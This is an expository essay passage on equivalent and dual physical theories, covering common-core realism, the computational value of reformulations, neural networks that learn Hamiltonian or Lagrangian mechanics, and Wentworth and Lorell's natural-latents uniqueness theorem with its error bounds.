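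De Haro (2021), in *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories*, builds the theories' common core by abstracting first the mathematics they share and then the shared part of their interpretations. The simplest way to abstract is to delete whatever the theories don't share. For van Fraassen's two clay universes, this removes the absolute velocities and keeps the relative velocity and the heat.

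Crossing out is sometimes too crude. Physicists can describe a particle by a function of position, ψ(x), or by a function of momentum,

φ(p) = (1/√(2πħ)) ∫ψ(x) e^(−ipx/ħ) dx.

Physicists treat the position and momentum wave functions as two ways of writing one vector in a Hilbert space, and keep position and momentum as operators on it. This removes only the special status that each quantity has in one of the descriptions. If we discarded both quantities because each is the starting point of only one description, hardly any physics would remain.

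De Haro's argument for believing the core is logical. Let T₁ and T₂ be two dual theories, interpreted so that they contradict each other, and let C be their core. Then

T₁ implies C, T₂ implies C, and T₁ implies not-T₂.

Someone who thinks that T₁ or T₂ is true, but can't find out which, can safely believe C, their common core. Le Bihan and Read had worried that a common core makes matters worse by adding a third candidate for what the world is like. De Haro answers that C doesn't compete with T₁ and T₂, because each implies it.

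The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish much by itself. "T₁ or T₂" also follows from each theory, and nobody would call that an account of the world. So C has to be a theory in its own right, and De Haro asks whether it has states, quantities, dynamics and a well-defined ontology. He also requires that the theories still match however they are extended to further phenomena. For example, a symmetry that holds at low energies may fail at high ones, and physicists who had treated the states it relates as the same would then have to distinguish them.

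As far as De Haro knows, no one has shown that any duality between theories that meet this last condition lacks a core. This is only mildly reassuring, since physicists have no complete formulation of the string theories that matter most here.

### Dawid and Franzmann's alternative

In December 2025 Dawid and Franzmann objected that a common core can exist and still be useless as a theory. They borrow the notion of a compression algorithm from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Newton's laws are an example, because we can use them to calculate a planet's positions for centuries from its position and velocity tonight. An almanac could list the same positions, but it would contain no principle for deriving them. Dawid and Franzmann argue that the core of two dual theories may be no better than an almanac, because its definition requires states, quantities and dynamics but no principles that generate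 them. Belief in such a core can't explain why predictions succeed, so the no-miracles argument doesn't support it.

Dawid and Franzmann do not object when a duality connects two versions of one theory, such as bosonic string theory with a circle of radius 2 and of radius ½. The core is then the whole of bosonic string theory. But most string dualities connect different theories, and physicists get their predictions by calculating within one of them. In quantum mechanics, Dawid and Franzmann think the core leaves out every division of the world into parts, and therefore the distinction between an instrument and what it measures.

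They instead separate realism from ontology. A realist should believe the full formal structure of a theory, including all the dual descriptions and the maps between them. The ontology depends on the conditions under which observers have access to the world. In quantum mechanics that access requires a division into subsystems, and in string theory it requires a regime in which things behave almost classically. Observers can't choose their ontology freely, because the dynamics and their place in the universe determine it.

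De Haro and Jeremy Butterfield can reply in several ways. They told Dawid and Franzmann privately that a division into subsystems can belong to the core if all the relevant maps preserve it. Dawid and Franzmann respond that the core then depends on physicists' judgement about which maps are relevant. That is true, but the weakness is hardly unique to this account, since the categorical test also depends on which arrows people choose.

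Calling the core an almanac is also too strong when physicists can write the core down. A core with a Hamiltonian has a rule for calculating later states from earlier ones. De Haro adds that physicists already use what the two sides of AdS/CFT share to study causality and the singularities inside black holes. A realist who believes the core may also believe one of the dual theories, since the two beliefs are compatible. De Haro and Cinti describe AdS/CFT as a single quantum theory with two very different classical limits. On that account, observers in different regimes could see different worlds without any need to separate realism from ontology.

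For the wider set of string theories, De Haro and Butterfield sometimes add structure to the dual theories before comparing them, and they hope to understand M-theory this way. Nobody has yet carried this out, so Dawid and Franzmann's objection stands for these theories for now.

Their own position has a similar difficulty. They describe realist commitment partly as trust in a theory's empirical adequacy, but van Fraassen, an empiricist, has that trust too. If belief in a common core can't explain successful predictions, it is unclear how belief without any ontology can. In quantum mechanics, they recommend realism about the algebraic relations between observables, which all divisions into subsystems share. These relations are effectively a common core, so in this case the dispute is mostly about whether to call them an ontology.

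### One settled pair and one open pair

The question of what equivalent theories have in common is settled for the position and momentum forms of quantum mechanics. It is still open for type IIA string theory on a circle with a radius of 1,000 string lengths and type IIB string theory on a circle with a radius of a thousandth of a string length.

| View | Position and momentum | Type IIA and type IIB |
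|---|---|---|
| Epistemic structural realism | We know the relations between states and observables, but not what a state is in itself | We know the shared structure, which nobody has fully written down |
| Ontic structural realism | Those relations are what exists | The same unwritten structure is what exists |
| Common-core realism | One state vector, with position and momentum as operators | The matching masses and other values, plus a theory of them that nobody has yet formulated |
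| Observer-based ontology | One theory, since changing from position to momentum leaves the division into subsystems alone | Observers should describe the large circle as space |

For position and momentum, every view gives a usable answer, but physicists had found the Hilbert space without using any of these views. For the string theories, physicists have yet to find what "shared structure" and "common core" refer to. Dawid and Franzmann do give an answer, the large circle, because strings move almost like ordinary objects in space only there. If both radii were close to one string length, neither description would be nearly classical, and their view would assign the circle no ontology. Their answer also concerns what observers should count as real in the conditions they live in, whereas the original question was which of the two circles, if either, exists.

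## Comparing equivalent formulations by calculation, extension and learning

Physicists don't use equivalent formulations interchangeably. A calculation that takes a page in one may take a hundred in another, and working in one may lead physicists to a successor theory that they wouldn't think of in the other. Most of these advantages can be explained without assuming that the more useful formulation is closer to the truth.

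### Pendulums and springs

A double pendulum has a second bob hanging from the first. Suppose both bobs have mass m and both rods are light and have length l. A physicist who works with forces writes two equations for each bob. These contain four unknown accelerations and two unknown tensions, so the physicist needs two more equations, which come from the fixed lengths of the rods. In Lagrange's formulation, the rods' angles θ₁ and θ₂ from the vertical are enough:

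L = ml²[θ̇₁² + ½θ̇₂² + θ̇₁θ̇₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂)] + mgl(2 cos θ₁ + cos θ₂).

The Euler–Lagrange equations for the two angles contain no tensions:

2θ̈₁ + θ̈₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + θ̇₂² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) + 2(g/l) sin θ₁ = 0

θ̈₂ + θ̈₁ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − θ̇₁² sin(θ₁ − θ₂) + (g/l) sin θ₂ = 0.

These equations have no general solution in ordinary formulas, so a computer has to calculate the motion in small steps. Here Hamilton's formulation helps. Take the 2 kg weight on its spring again, released at x = 1 m with an energy of 4 J. The obvious method for a step of length h is

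new x = x + hp/2, new p = p − 8hx.

A second method calculates the new p first and uses it, instead of the old p, to find the new x. With h = 0.1 s, the first method multiplies the energy by 1.04 at every step, so after 10 seconds the weight has about 202 J. The second method keeps the energy between 3.6 and 4.4 J however long the calculation runs. It preserves areas in phase space, as the true motion does, while the first method enlarges them by 4% per step. Mathematicians call methods of the second kind symplectic integrators, and astronomers use them to follow planets over billions of years.

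This doesn't show that the world consists of positions and momenta. If we eliminate p from the second method, we get

(next x − 2x + previous x)/h² = −4x,

which is Newton's equation ẍ = −4x with time cut into steps. One can also derive it from a Lagrangian whose action is a sum over those steps. All three formulations contain the good method, and Hamilton's makes it easiest to see why it works.

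### Gluons and a one-line formula

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists traditionally calculate how likely they are to scatter in a given way by adding up terms represented by Feynman diagrams. Even in the simplest approximation, the number of diagrams grows very fast with the number of gluons. Hunt (2024), in *Staying on-shell*, gives 4 diagrams for four gluons, 25 for five and 220 for six. Shadmi (2023) puts the number for ten gluons at about 10 million.

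In 1985 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor worked out the six-gluon case and, as Zhen Liu (2026), in *Massive Helicity Amplitudes ALT Shift*, recalls, took 25 pages to present the results. A year later they guessed a formula for any number of gluons n. It applies when two gluons, i and j, have one helicity (the direction of spin relative to motion) and all the others have the opposite one, if we count incoming gluons as reversed. The full amplitude is a sum of parts, one for each cyclic order of the gluons. Apart from constants, the squared size of one part is

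|A|² = sᵢⱼ⁴ / (s₁₂ s₂₃ … sₙ₁), where sₐᵦ = 2EₐEᵦ(1 − cos θₐᵦ).

E is a gluon's energy and θₐᵦ the angle between two gluons' directions. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved the formula in 1988.

Most of the terms in the diagrams cancel because of gauge freedom. Shadmi points out that a massless particle like the gluon has two independent spin states, but physicists describe it with a four-component field. Each diagram depends on the choice of gauge, but their sum doesn't. A newer method, on-shell recursion, uses only physical states and builds the amplitudes for many particles from those for three.

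Here the difference in difficulty is related to ontology, since much of the extra labour comes from variables that may be surplus structure. But physicists knew about gauge freedom long before they found the formula, and the labour alone can't establish that those variables stand for nothing. Feynman diagrams also work for any theory with a Lagrangian, whereas on-shell recursion works for many theories but not all.

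Dualities can make an even larger difference to how easy a calculation is. In N = 4 Yang–Mills theory, the usual calculations fail when the interaction strength λ is large. In 2001 Giuseppe Policastro, Dam Son and Andrei Starinets found the viscosity of a hot plasma in this theory by calculating how a black hole in the dual theory absorbs gravitational waves. At very large λ, the viscosity divided by the entropy per unit volume is ħ/4πk. When λ is small, calculations are easier in the Yang–Mills theory. If ease of calculation were a guide to what exists, the world would contain gravity when λ is large but not when it is small, even though the duality holds in both cases.

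### Feynman on the next theory

In his 1965 Nobel lecture, Richard Feynman argued that theories with the same predictions can still differ for someone looking for a new theory, because they suggest different modifications. His own work was an example. Around 1940 he and John Wheeler had reformulated classical electrodynamics without fields, so that charges act directly on one another, partly forwards and partly backwards in time. Because the force on a charge depends on where other charges were and will be, no Hamiltonian can generate the future from the state at one moment, but the theory does have an action for whole paths. Feynman therefore needed a way to get quantum mechanics from an action.

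The usual way starts from Hamilton's equations. For two quantities A and B, physicists define the Poisson bracket

{A, B} = (∂A/∂x)(∂B/∂p) − (∂A/∂p)(∂B/∂x).

Hamilton's equations then take the form dA/dt = {A, H}, and {x, p} = 1. In 1925 Dirac noticed that replacing {A, B} with (AB − BA)/iħ turns these into the laws of matrix mechanics. {x, p} = 1 becomes XP − PX = iħ1, the rule Heisenberg's arrays obey.

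Feynman found the start of another route in a paper that Dirac had published in 1933. In the resulting path-integral formulation, a particle's amplitude for getting from one place to another is a sum over all paths, each of which contributes the phase

e^(iS/ħ),

where S is the path's action. Because S hardly varies near the classical path, the paths there have almost the same phase and reinforce one another. Elsewhere the phases vary rapidly and cancel. This explains why large objects follow the path that Lagrange's equations give.

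Both routes lead to the same quantum mechanics for ordinary particles, so their success doesn't favour Hamilton's ontology or Lagrange's. It does support Frost-Arnold and Magnus's advice to keep extra structure that may be useful for developing a theory further. A successor theory can also show which differences matter. For instance, L = v² and L = 2v² give the same free motion, but in quantum mechanics the wavelength is h/p, so at the same speed a body with the second Lagrangian has half the wavelength. An interference experiment would distinguish the two, as would a classical collision. By contrast, adding xv to the oscillator's Lagrangian, which changed the canonical momentum from 3.2 to 3.8, multiplies the amplitude of every path between two endpoints by the same phase and changes no probability.

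### Hunt on understanding without new facts

Philosophers disagree about whether such advantages are merely practical. Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand why something happens is to know its correct explanations and how they are related. On this view, two formulations that contain the same explanations provide the same understanding, and switching between them adds only convenience. Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, calls this view explanationism and rejects it. On Hunt's own account, conceptualism, a reformulation changes our understanding if it changes what we need to know, or what is enough to know, to present an explanation.

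Hunt's example is a coordinate that doesn't appear in the Lagrangian, such as the angle θ of a planet going round the sun. If the sun's attraction gives a potential energy of −k/r,

L = ½m(ṙ² + r²θ̇²) + k/r.

Because θ itself is absent, the corresponding momentum mr²θ̇ has a constant value α. In the Hamiltonian we can simply insert that value:

H = pᵣ²/2m + α²/2mr² − k/r.

In Hamilton's formulation of a planet's orbit, the angular momentum is a constant, α, so only the distance r and its momentum remain as variables. In Lagrange's formulation, θ̇ is still a variable, and replacing it with α/mr² in L gives the term +α²/2mr², which has the wrong sign and would pull the planet inwards. Both formulations give the same orbits, but someone who uses Hamilton's learns that the angle can be left out from the start.

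Changing from Roman to Arabic numerals changes what we need to know to multiply, and Hunt includes it among his cases in *Symmetry and Reformulation*. With Arabic numerals, the products of the digits and a rule for columns are enough to multiply any two numbers. Writing V instead of 5 throughout our usual number system doesn't change what we need to know, so it doesn't count as a relevant reformulation.

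An explanationist can reply that Hunt's planet example concerns our understanding of Hamiltonians, not of planets. Hunt answers that we can grasp an explanation only by representing it somehow, so a nontrivial change in how we understand the explanation also changes how we understand the phenomenon. This is the weakest step in his argument. We need some concepts to understand an orbit, but it doesn't follow that different concepts give us a different understanding of it.

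Hunt's case is stronger against the claim that reformulations are only convenient. Some Feynman diagrams fall into separate pieces, and physicists can ignore them when calculating how particles interact. Learning this saves labour, but it is also a discovery about the theory, even for someone who could calculate everything instantly. *Staying on-shell* separates methodological gains, such as shorter calculations with fewer mistakes, from intellectual ones, such as revealing a hidden pattern. In *On the Value of Reformulating* (2025), Hunt places his view between deflationary and metaphysical accounts.

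Whoever is right, nothing follows about ontology, because Hunt argues from the assumption that the two formulations describe the same facts. Someone who agrees with North or Curiel that one formulation describes the world better has to argue for that separately.

### Networks that choose their own mechanics

People who prefer Hamilton's or Lagrange's formulation may do so only because of how they were taught. Neural networks offer a rough test of this. A network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step to reduce errors in its output.

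Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built networks that could learn Hamilton's equations, Lagrange's or something else. For each physical system, a network learns a function S of position x and velocity y. A final layer shared by all the systems then predicts the acceleration from S and its derivatives. Its terms are built from four vectors (x, y, Sₓ and Sᵧ) and six matrices (the second derivatives Sₓₓ, Sᵧᵧ and Sₓᵧ and their inverses). Each term is a vector alone or a vector multiplied by one or two matrices, which gives 4 + 24 + 144 = 172 terms. The term Sₓ, with a minus sign, gives Hamilton's equation for momentum. Two others make up the Lagrangian prediction, Sᵧᵧ⁻¹(Sₓ − Sₓᵧy).

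The first system was an oscillator, for which the correct answer is simply an acceleration of −x. The network predicted the motion well, but 42 of its weights were significant, together accounting for 99% of the total size of the weights. There were so many because an oscillator's energy is quadratic, which makes the second derivatives of S constant and dozens of terms multiples of one another.

Fu and colleagues then added a pendulum, a gravitational problem, a relativistic oscillator and two invented systems, and repeated the training with 1,000 random starting points. They fitted each S to c₁T + c₂V, where T is the kinetic energy and V the potential energy, and classified S as Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign and as Lagrangian if they had opposite signs. On the oscillator or the pendulum alone, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. From the gravitational problem onwards,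 most were Lagrangian. For a double pendulum, a Lagrangian fit to the networks' terms had an R² of 0.97, against 0.73 for a Hamiltonian fit (1 is a perfect match). For the relativistic oscillator, the two were almost equal, at 0.9999 and 0.9995.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the Lagrangian is "all you need", but their choice of inputs may have determined that result. The networks received positions and velocities, whereas Hamilton's equations require momenta. In the relativistic systems momentum isn't proportional to velocity, so the Hamiltonian form couldn't fit them well. They concede this and say that their result is therefore "not extremely surprising". They suggest letting the networks learn their own coordinates next.

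The early preference for Hamiltonians is also doubtful evidence. In the first three systems the acceleration is −V′(x). A network that predicts it from −Sₓ will be right if S = cT + V for any value of c, positive or negative, because T doesn't depend on x. The sign of c, which separates a Hamiltonian from a Lagrangian, therefore doesn't affect the prediction, so the sign the network learns probably reflects the training procedure more than the physics.

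Fu and colleagues answer the question in their title with a qualified yes, because the main pattern in the final layer was strongly correlated across 50 networks. But they report in an appendix that for the four simplest systems this pattern corresponds mainly to the true acceleration. The correlation therefore largely shows that the networks make the same predictions, which makes them empirically equivalent but doesn't show that they agree on a theory.

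In an earlier experiment, from 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University trained networks on videos of moving objects without specifying any variables. For a double pendulum, their method estimated that the state has about 4.7 dimensions, close to the correct four (two angles and their rates of change). Two of the variables it found corresponded loosely to the angles, but the researchers couldn't identify the others. New training runs produced different variables, though the number of variables was much more stable.

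### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit those predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and didn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

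The test was harder for the transformer than for the comparison model. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, so a heavier planet follows nearly the same orbit. The planet's mass therefore has almost no effect on the data, though the force depends on it. Acceleration would have been a fairer target. But the difficulty with mass doesn't explain why the formulas got the dependence on distance wrong.

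Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that part of the reason was how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own initially random code. After training, the codes still reflected the order of the bins so poorly that a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many recent positions the network could use, and checked how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from its internal activity.

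| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given two positions can use Newton's method, because his law determines the next position from the current and previous ones. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse, as Kepler did, and continue along it. Liu and colleagues describe the two networks as having learned Newton's and Kepler's world models.

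For one planet and a fixed sun, these are two descriptions of the same orbits, and one can convert between them. For example, half the length of the ellipse, a, can be calculated from the distance r and speed v using 1/a = 2/r − v²/GM. Both networks therefore have access to both sets of quantities, so the table shows only which set is easier to read off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a test finds only what researchers look for, and Vafa and colleagues warn that it can't establish which of several readable quantities a network uses.

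The two descriptions stop being equivalent when a second heavy planet disturbs the first, because the orbit is then no longer a fixed ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations. On the orbits they tested, the networks given more positions made better predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the networks by accuracy alone would therefore have favored Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces.

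## Natural latents: what the uniqueness theorem settles

The networks that tracked Newton's forces and those that tracked Kepler's ellipses had different internal variables, although both predicted the orbits of the same planets. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when such variables must determine each other. The theorem is about information, so stating it requires a measure of uncertainty.

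That measure is entropy. If a variable Y has possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average entropy Y still has for someone who knows X. It is zero exactly when Y is a function of X. For example, if Y is the number on a fair die and X is whether that number is even, then H(Y|X) is 1.58 bits and H(X|Y) is zero, so one can translate from the number to its parity but not back.

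### Two predictors and two conditions

Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their models give the same probability to every combination of values, but explain the observations with different latent variables. (Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe into the same two parts, which is a substantial assumption.) A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

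- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Λ is a function of X₁ alone, and also a function of X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks. Either chunk's state determines the temperature almost exactly. Given the temperature, knowing one chunk's state barely helps predict the other's.

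Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Bob's latent only has to mediate, which means that it explains all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

### The proof

Suppose Bob's latent Λ mediates and Alice's latent Λ′ is redundant. Anyone can then compute Λ′ from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. Two independent results can't always agree unless only one result is possible. If Λ′ could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, for instance, the two results would differ half the time. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

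The uniqueness result follows immediately. If both latents are natural, each mediates and is redundant, so each is a function of the other and the map between them is one-to-one. If only Alice's latent is natural, hers is a function of Bob's, but his need not be a function of hers.

Conversely, only natural latents carry this guarantee. The observation X₁ is a mediator, because once X₁ is known, nothing in it is left to depend on X₂. Bob could therefore use X₁ as his latent or, by the same argument, X₂. So Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

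The converse is weaker than it looks because Alice's guarantee must cover the case where Bob's latent is just a copy of one of the two observations, which few scientists would call an explanation. If we limited Bob to more reasonable latents, Alice might be able to guarantee translation for some latents that aren't natural.

### The error bound and a biased coin

The theorem also covers latents that only nearly meet the conditions. Let ε_med be the mediation error, the number of bits of information that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows Λ. Let ε_red be the redundancy error, the larger of H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂). Then

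H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its median exactly, but the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, mostly from cases where the coin is nearly fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

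This bound holds but is loose. Only one of the two redundancy conditions has any error, so counting them separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits. Someone who knows the bias and guesses the median from it will be wrong about 1.3% of the time.

When a latent is large, a conditional entropy that is small relative to its size can still leave its exact value hard to guess. If Alice's latent has a million bits and Bob's leaves only 10 of them undetermined, Bob knows nearly everything about hers, but his best guess at its exact value may be right only once in 1,024 tries. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* notes in a footnote that low conditional entropy may not imply that some function gives the right answer with high probability.

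### Velocity and momentum

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorem to the disputed cases from physics, but doing so is easy when both sides agree on X₁ and X₂.

Let X₁ be a short film of the 2 kg weight on its frictionless spring, and X₂ a short film of it a minute later. Alice's latent is the weight's position and velocity at release, (x, v), and Bob's is its position and momentum at release, (x, p). The motion is deterministic and reversible, so either film is enough to work out the whole state at release, which makes both latents redundant. Both also mediate, because someone who knows that state can predict both films and would learn nothing about one from the other. Both latents are therefore natural, and the theorem correctly implies a one-to-one function between them, given by p = 2v.

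The shifted momentum p′ = 2v + x passes equally well, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the momentum is 3.2 or 3.8 kg m/s. The energy, 4 J, is redundant but isn't a natural latent. It doesn't determine where the weight is in its cycle, so the first film still helps to predict the second for someone who knows only the energy. If X₁ and X₂ are single photographs instead of films, the full state is no longer redundant, since a weight at x = 0.6 m could be moving either way.

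Wentworth and Lorell describe random processes in which one part of the state is almost certainly conserved over a long time while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The conserved part, which can be energy, is then an approximate natural latent between the early state and the late one.

### Voltage

Two engineers, Alice and Bob, connect ideal voltmeters to the same power supply, and both meters read 5 V. Alice's latent is the voltage difference between the terminals, and Bob's is a pair of potentials, which might be 105 V and 100 V or 5 V and 0 V. Each latent explains why the readings agree.

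Alice's latent is natural because either reading is enough to determine the difference. Bob's isn't, because a reading of 5 V is compatible with both of his pairs and many others. If he considers 16 pairs equally likely for each difference, his latent has a redundancy error of 4 bits, and more measurements of the same kind won't reduce it. Bob can therefore translate his latent into Alice's by subtracting one potential from the other, but she can't translate hers into his because she can't recover the offset. If Bob sets the lower terminal to 0 V by convention, his pair becomes a function of the difference, and his latent is natural too.

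The offset drops out without any argument about whether it is real. This shows only that another predictor can work without the offset, which a realist about potentials already knew. It doesn't prove that the offset is surplus structure.

The theorem gives a similar result for the Aharonov–Bohm effect. If X₁ and X₂ are the fringe patterns from two runs with the same coil, the natural latent is the phase difference eΦ/ħ, up to whole turns. People who believe in the field inside the coil, the potential outside it or the holonomy around it can all compute that phase. The theorem gives them no reason to agree about which of the three exists.

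### Pilot waves and many worlds

Let X₁ be the mark that a silver atom leaves on the plate, and X₂ a photograph of the plate. The natural latent is whether the mark is high or low. These two values have probabilities of 64% and 36%, so the latent has an entropy of 0.94 bits.

A pilot-wave theorist explains both records by the wave function and the atom's starting height. That height isn't redundant, because a high mark shows only that the atom started somewhere in the top 64% of the beam. A many-worlds theorist can't use the wave function alone as the latent, because it contains both results and doesn't explain why the two records agree, so this theorist has to add which branch the records belong to. Both latents then determine whether the mark is high or low, so the theorists must agree about it.

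The theorem implies nothing about the atom's path or the branch with the other mark. It assumes that both theorists assign the same probabilities to the records, which critics of the many-worlds view dispute.

### What a one-to-one function doesn't preserve

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of a variable's values, not on the values themselves. Suppose Alice records temperatures of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and Bob records the same four states as C, A, D and B. The two latents determine each other perfectly. But Bob's letters don't show the order or spacing of the temperatures, such as the fact that 20 is halfway between 10 and 30. He would need a table matching letters to temperatures to recover that information.

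The isomorphism that Wentworth and Lorell prove is therefore only informational, meaning that it preserves which values are the same and which are different. A structural isomorphism would also preserve distances, laws or whatever else the theories' supporters care about. On Poincaré's disc, the map from flat positions to measured distances is one-to-one all the way to the edge, so under the theorem a finite flat world and an infinite curved one count as the same latent. The same applies to Newton's forces, because the force on the weight, −8x, is a function of its position, which realists about forces don't deny.

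The theorem helps with the second and third of the five checks, since it shows which variables map to each other and what the map leaves out. It doesn't help with the fourth, whether the remainder represents anything. Strict empiricists don't need that check, but for realists most of the original disagreement remains.

A one-to-one function may also be impractical to compute. The product of two large prime numbers determines both of them, apart from their order, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them. Wentworth and Lorell promise only that translation is possible in principle, and leave Alice and Bob to work out which of their words refer to which latents.

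### Exact natural latents are rare

The theorem is useful only if a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists if and only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that common value.

A little noise usually destroys this. Suppose two voltmeters can differ by 0.01 V. A reading of 5.00 on one can occur with 5.01 on the other, 5.01 with 5.02, and so on up the scale. A function that gives the same answer for both voltmeters must then give the same answer for every reading, so it contains no information.

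*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects this to older results. In 1973 Gács and Körner measured the largest variable that two people can each compute from their own observation. In 1975 Wyner measured the least information that a mediator must carry. The mutual information, H(X₁) − H(X₁|X₂), lies between these two quantities, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. The table gives all three in bits for a pair of binary observations.

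| Relation between the two bits | Both can compute | Mutual information | Needed to mediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A fair coin replaces the second bit 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| The second bit is wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

The bits in the second row are still almost the same, but they have no exact natural latent. The voltage example needs ideal voltmeters for the same reason.

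### Latents with extra randomness

Approximate natural latents come in two kinds. The theorem uses the deterministic kind, which requires that Λ have little entropy left given either observation. The coin's exact bias fails this condition badly, because no number of flips determines all its decimal places. The stochastic kind requires only that Λ and X₂ carry little further information about each other given X₁, and that the same hold with the observations exchanged. Λ can then contain random noise unrelated to either observation. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) explains that the guarantee is also weaker, because Alice can compute her latent from Bob's only with the help of independent noise.

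Even the stochastic conditions have a minimum error when observations are noisy. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates this minimum for two normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ. If the latent explains all of the correlation, the larger redundancy error is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This minimum is 0.46 bits for ρ = 0.9 and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but it drops to zero if the measurements are identical. Leaving some correlation unexplained can lower the redundancy error, but for ρ = 0.9 at least one of the three errors must still be 0.18 bits or more.

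The coin behaves similarly. A second batch of flips doubles Carol's data and halves the variance of her estimate, which adds half a bit of information regardless of batch length. This redundancy error is tolerable because two batches of 1,000 flips share nearly 4 bits. The median has a much smaller redundancy error, but it is a poor mediator because it accounts for less than 1 of those bits.

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that if a good stochastic latent exists, so does a good deterministic one, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but they later withdrew it. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen describe finding a step that fails in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They still thought the claim was true, because in their numerical searches the total error of the best deterministic latent was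 never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. It was written with help from language models and passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. The proof shows that, for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell's value for C was 1,771, which contributors to the discussion that followed reduced to 698 and then 96.

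So the question of principle appears to be settled, but the constant is still too large for most practical purposes. With C = 96, if a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the theorem guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 0.96 bits. If the true constant is close to 2, as Lorell expects, that bound would fall to about 0.02 bits.

A stricter claim, which would bound each error separately, is false. Suppose two bits differ 10% of the time, and a stochastic latent copies the first bit 1% of the time and is otherwise blank. This latent explains 1% of the information that the bits share and has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent that explains at least as much has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, which is 100 times larger, and making the copying rarer increases this ratio without limit. The proved result avoids this problem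 by adding the errors together, so that a decrease in one can offset an increase in another.

### When predictions only nearly agree

The error bound allows for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but Alice and Bob must still assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example of what can go wrong when they don't. X₁ is a message of a million random bits sent through a channel, and X₂ is the output. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that it outputs pure noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

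The million-bit message is itself a natural latent for Alice, and an empty latent is natural for Bob, both with errors of about a billionth of a bit. Yet their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual information-theoretic measure. So no general theorem can guarantee that predictors who are close by this measure have similar natural latents.

The example is also a good reason to distrust the measure. Fifty bits is little compared with a million, but Alice and Bob disagree about almost every message the channel will ever carry, so it would be odd if their concepts matched. Readers of the post made the related point that a short paper reporting one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a whole field.

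One partial remedy is a latent built by redrawing each observation at random given all the others. It changes by a limited amount when the predictions change, but this bound loosens as the number of observations grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) offers another, showing that if a latent over a weighted mixture of several models stays approximately natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model separately.

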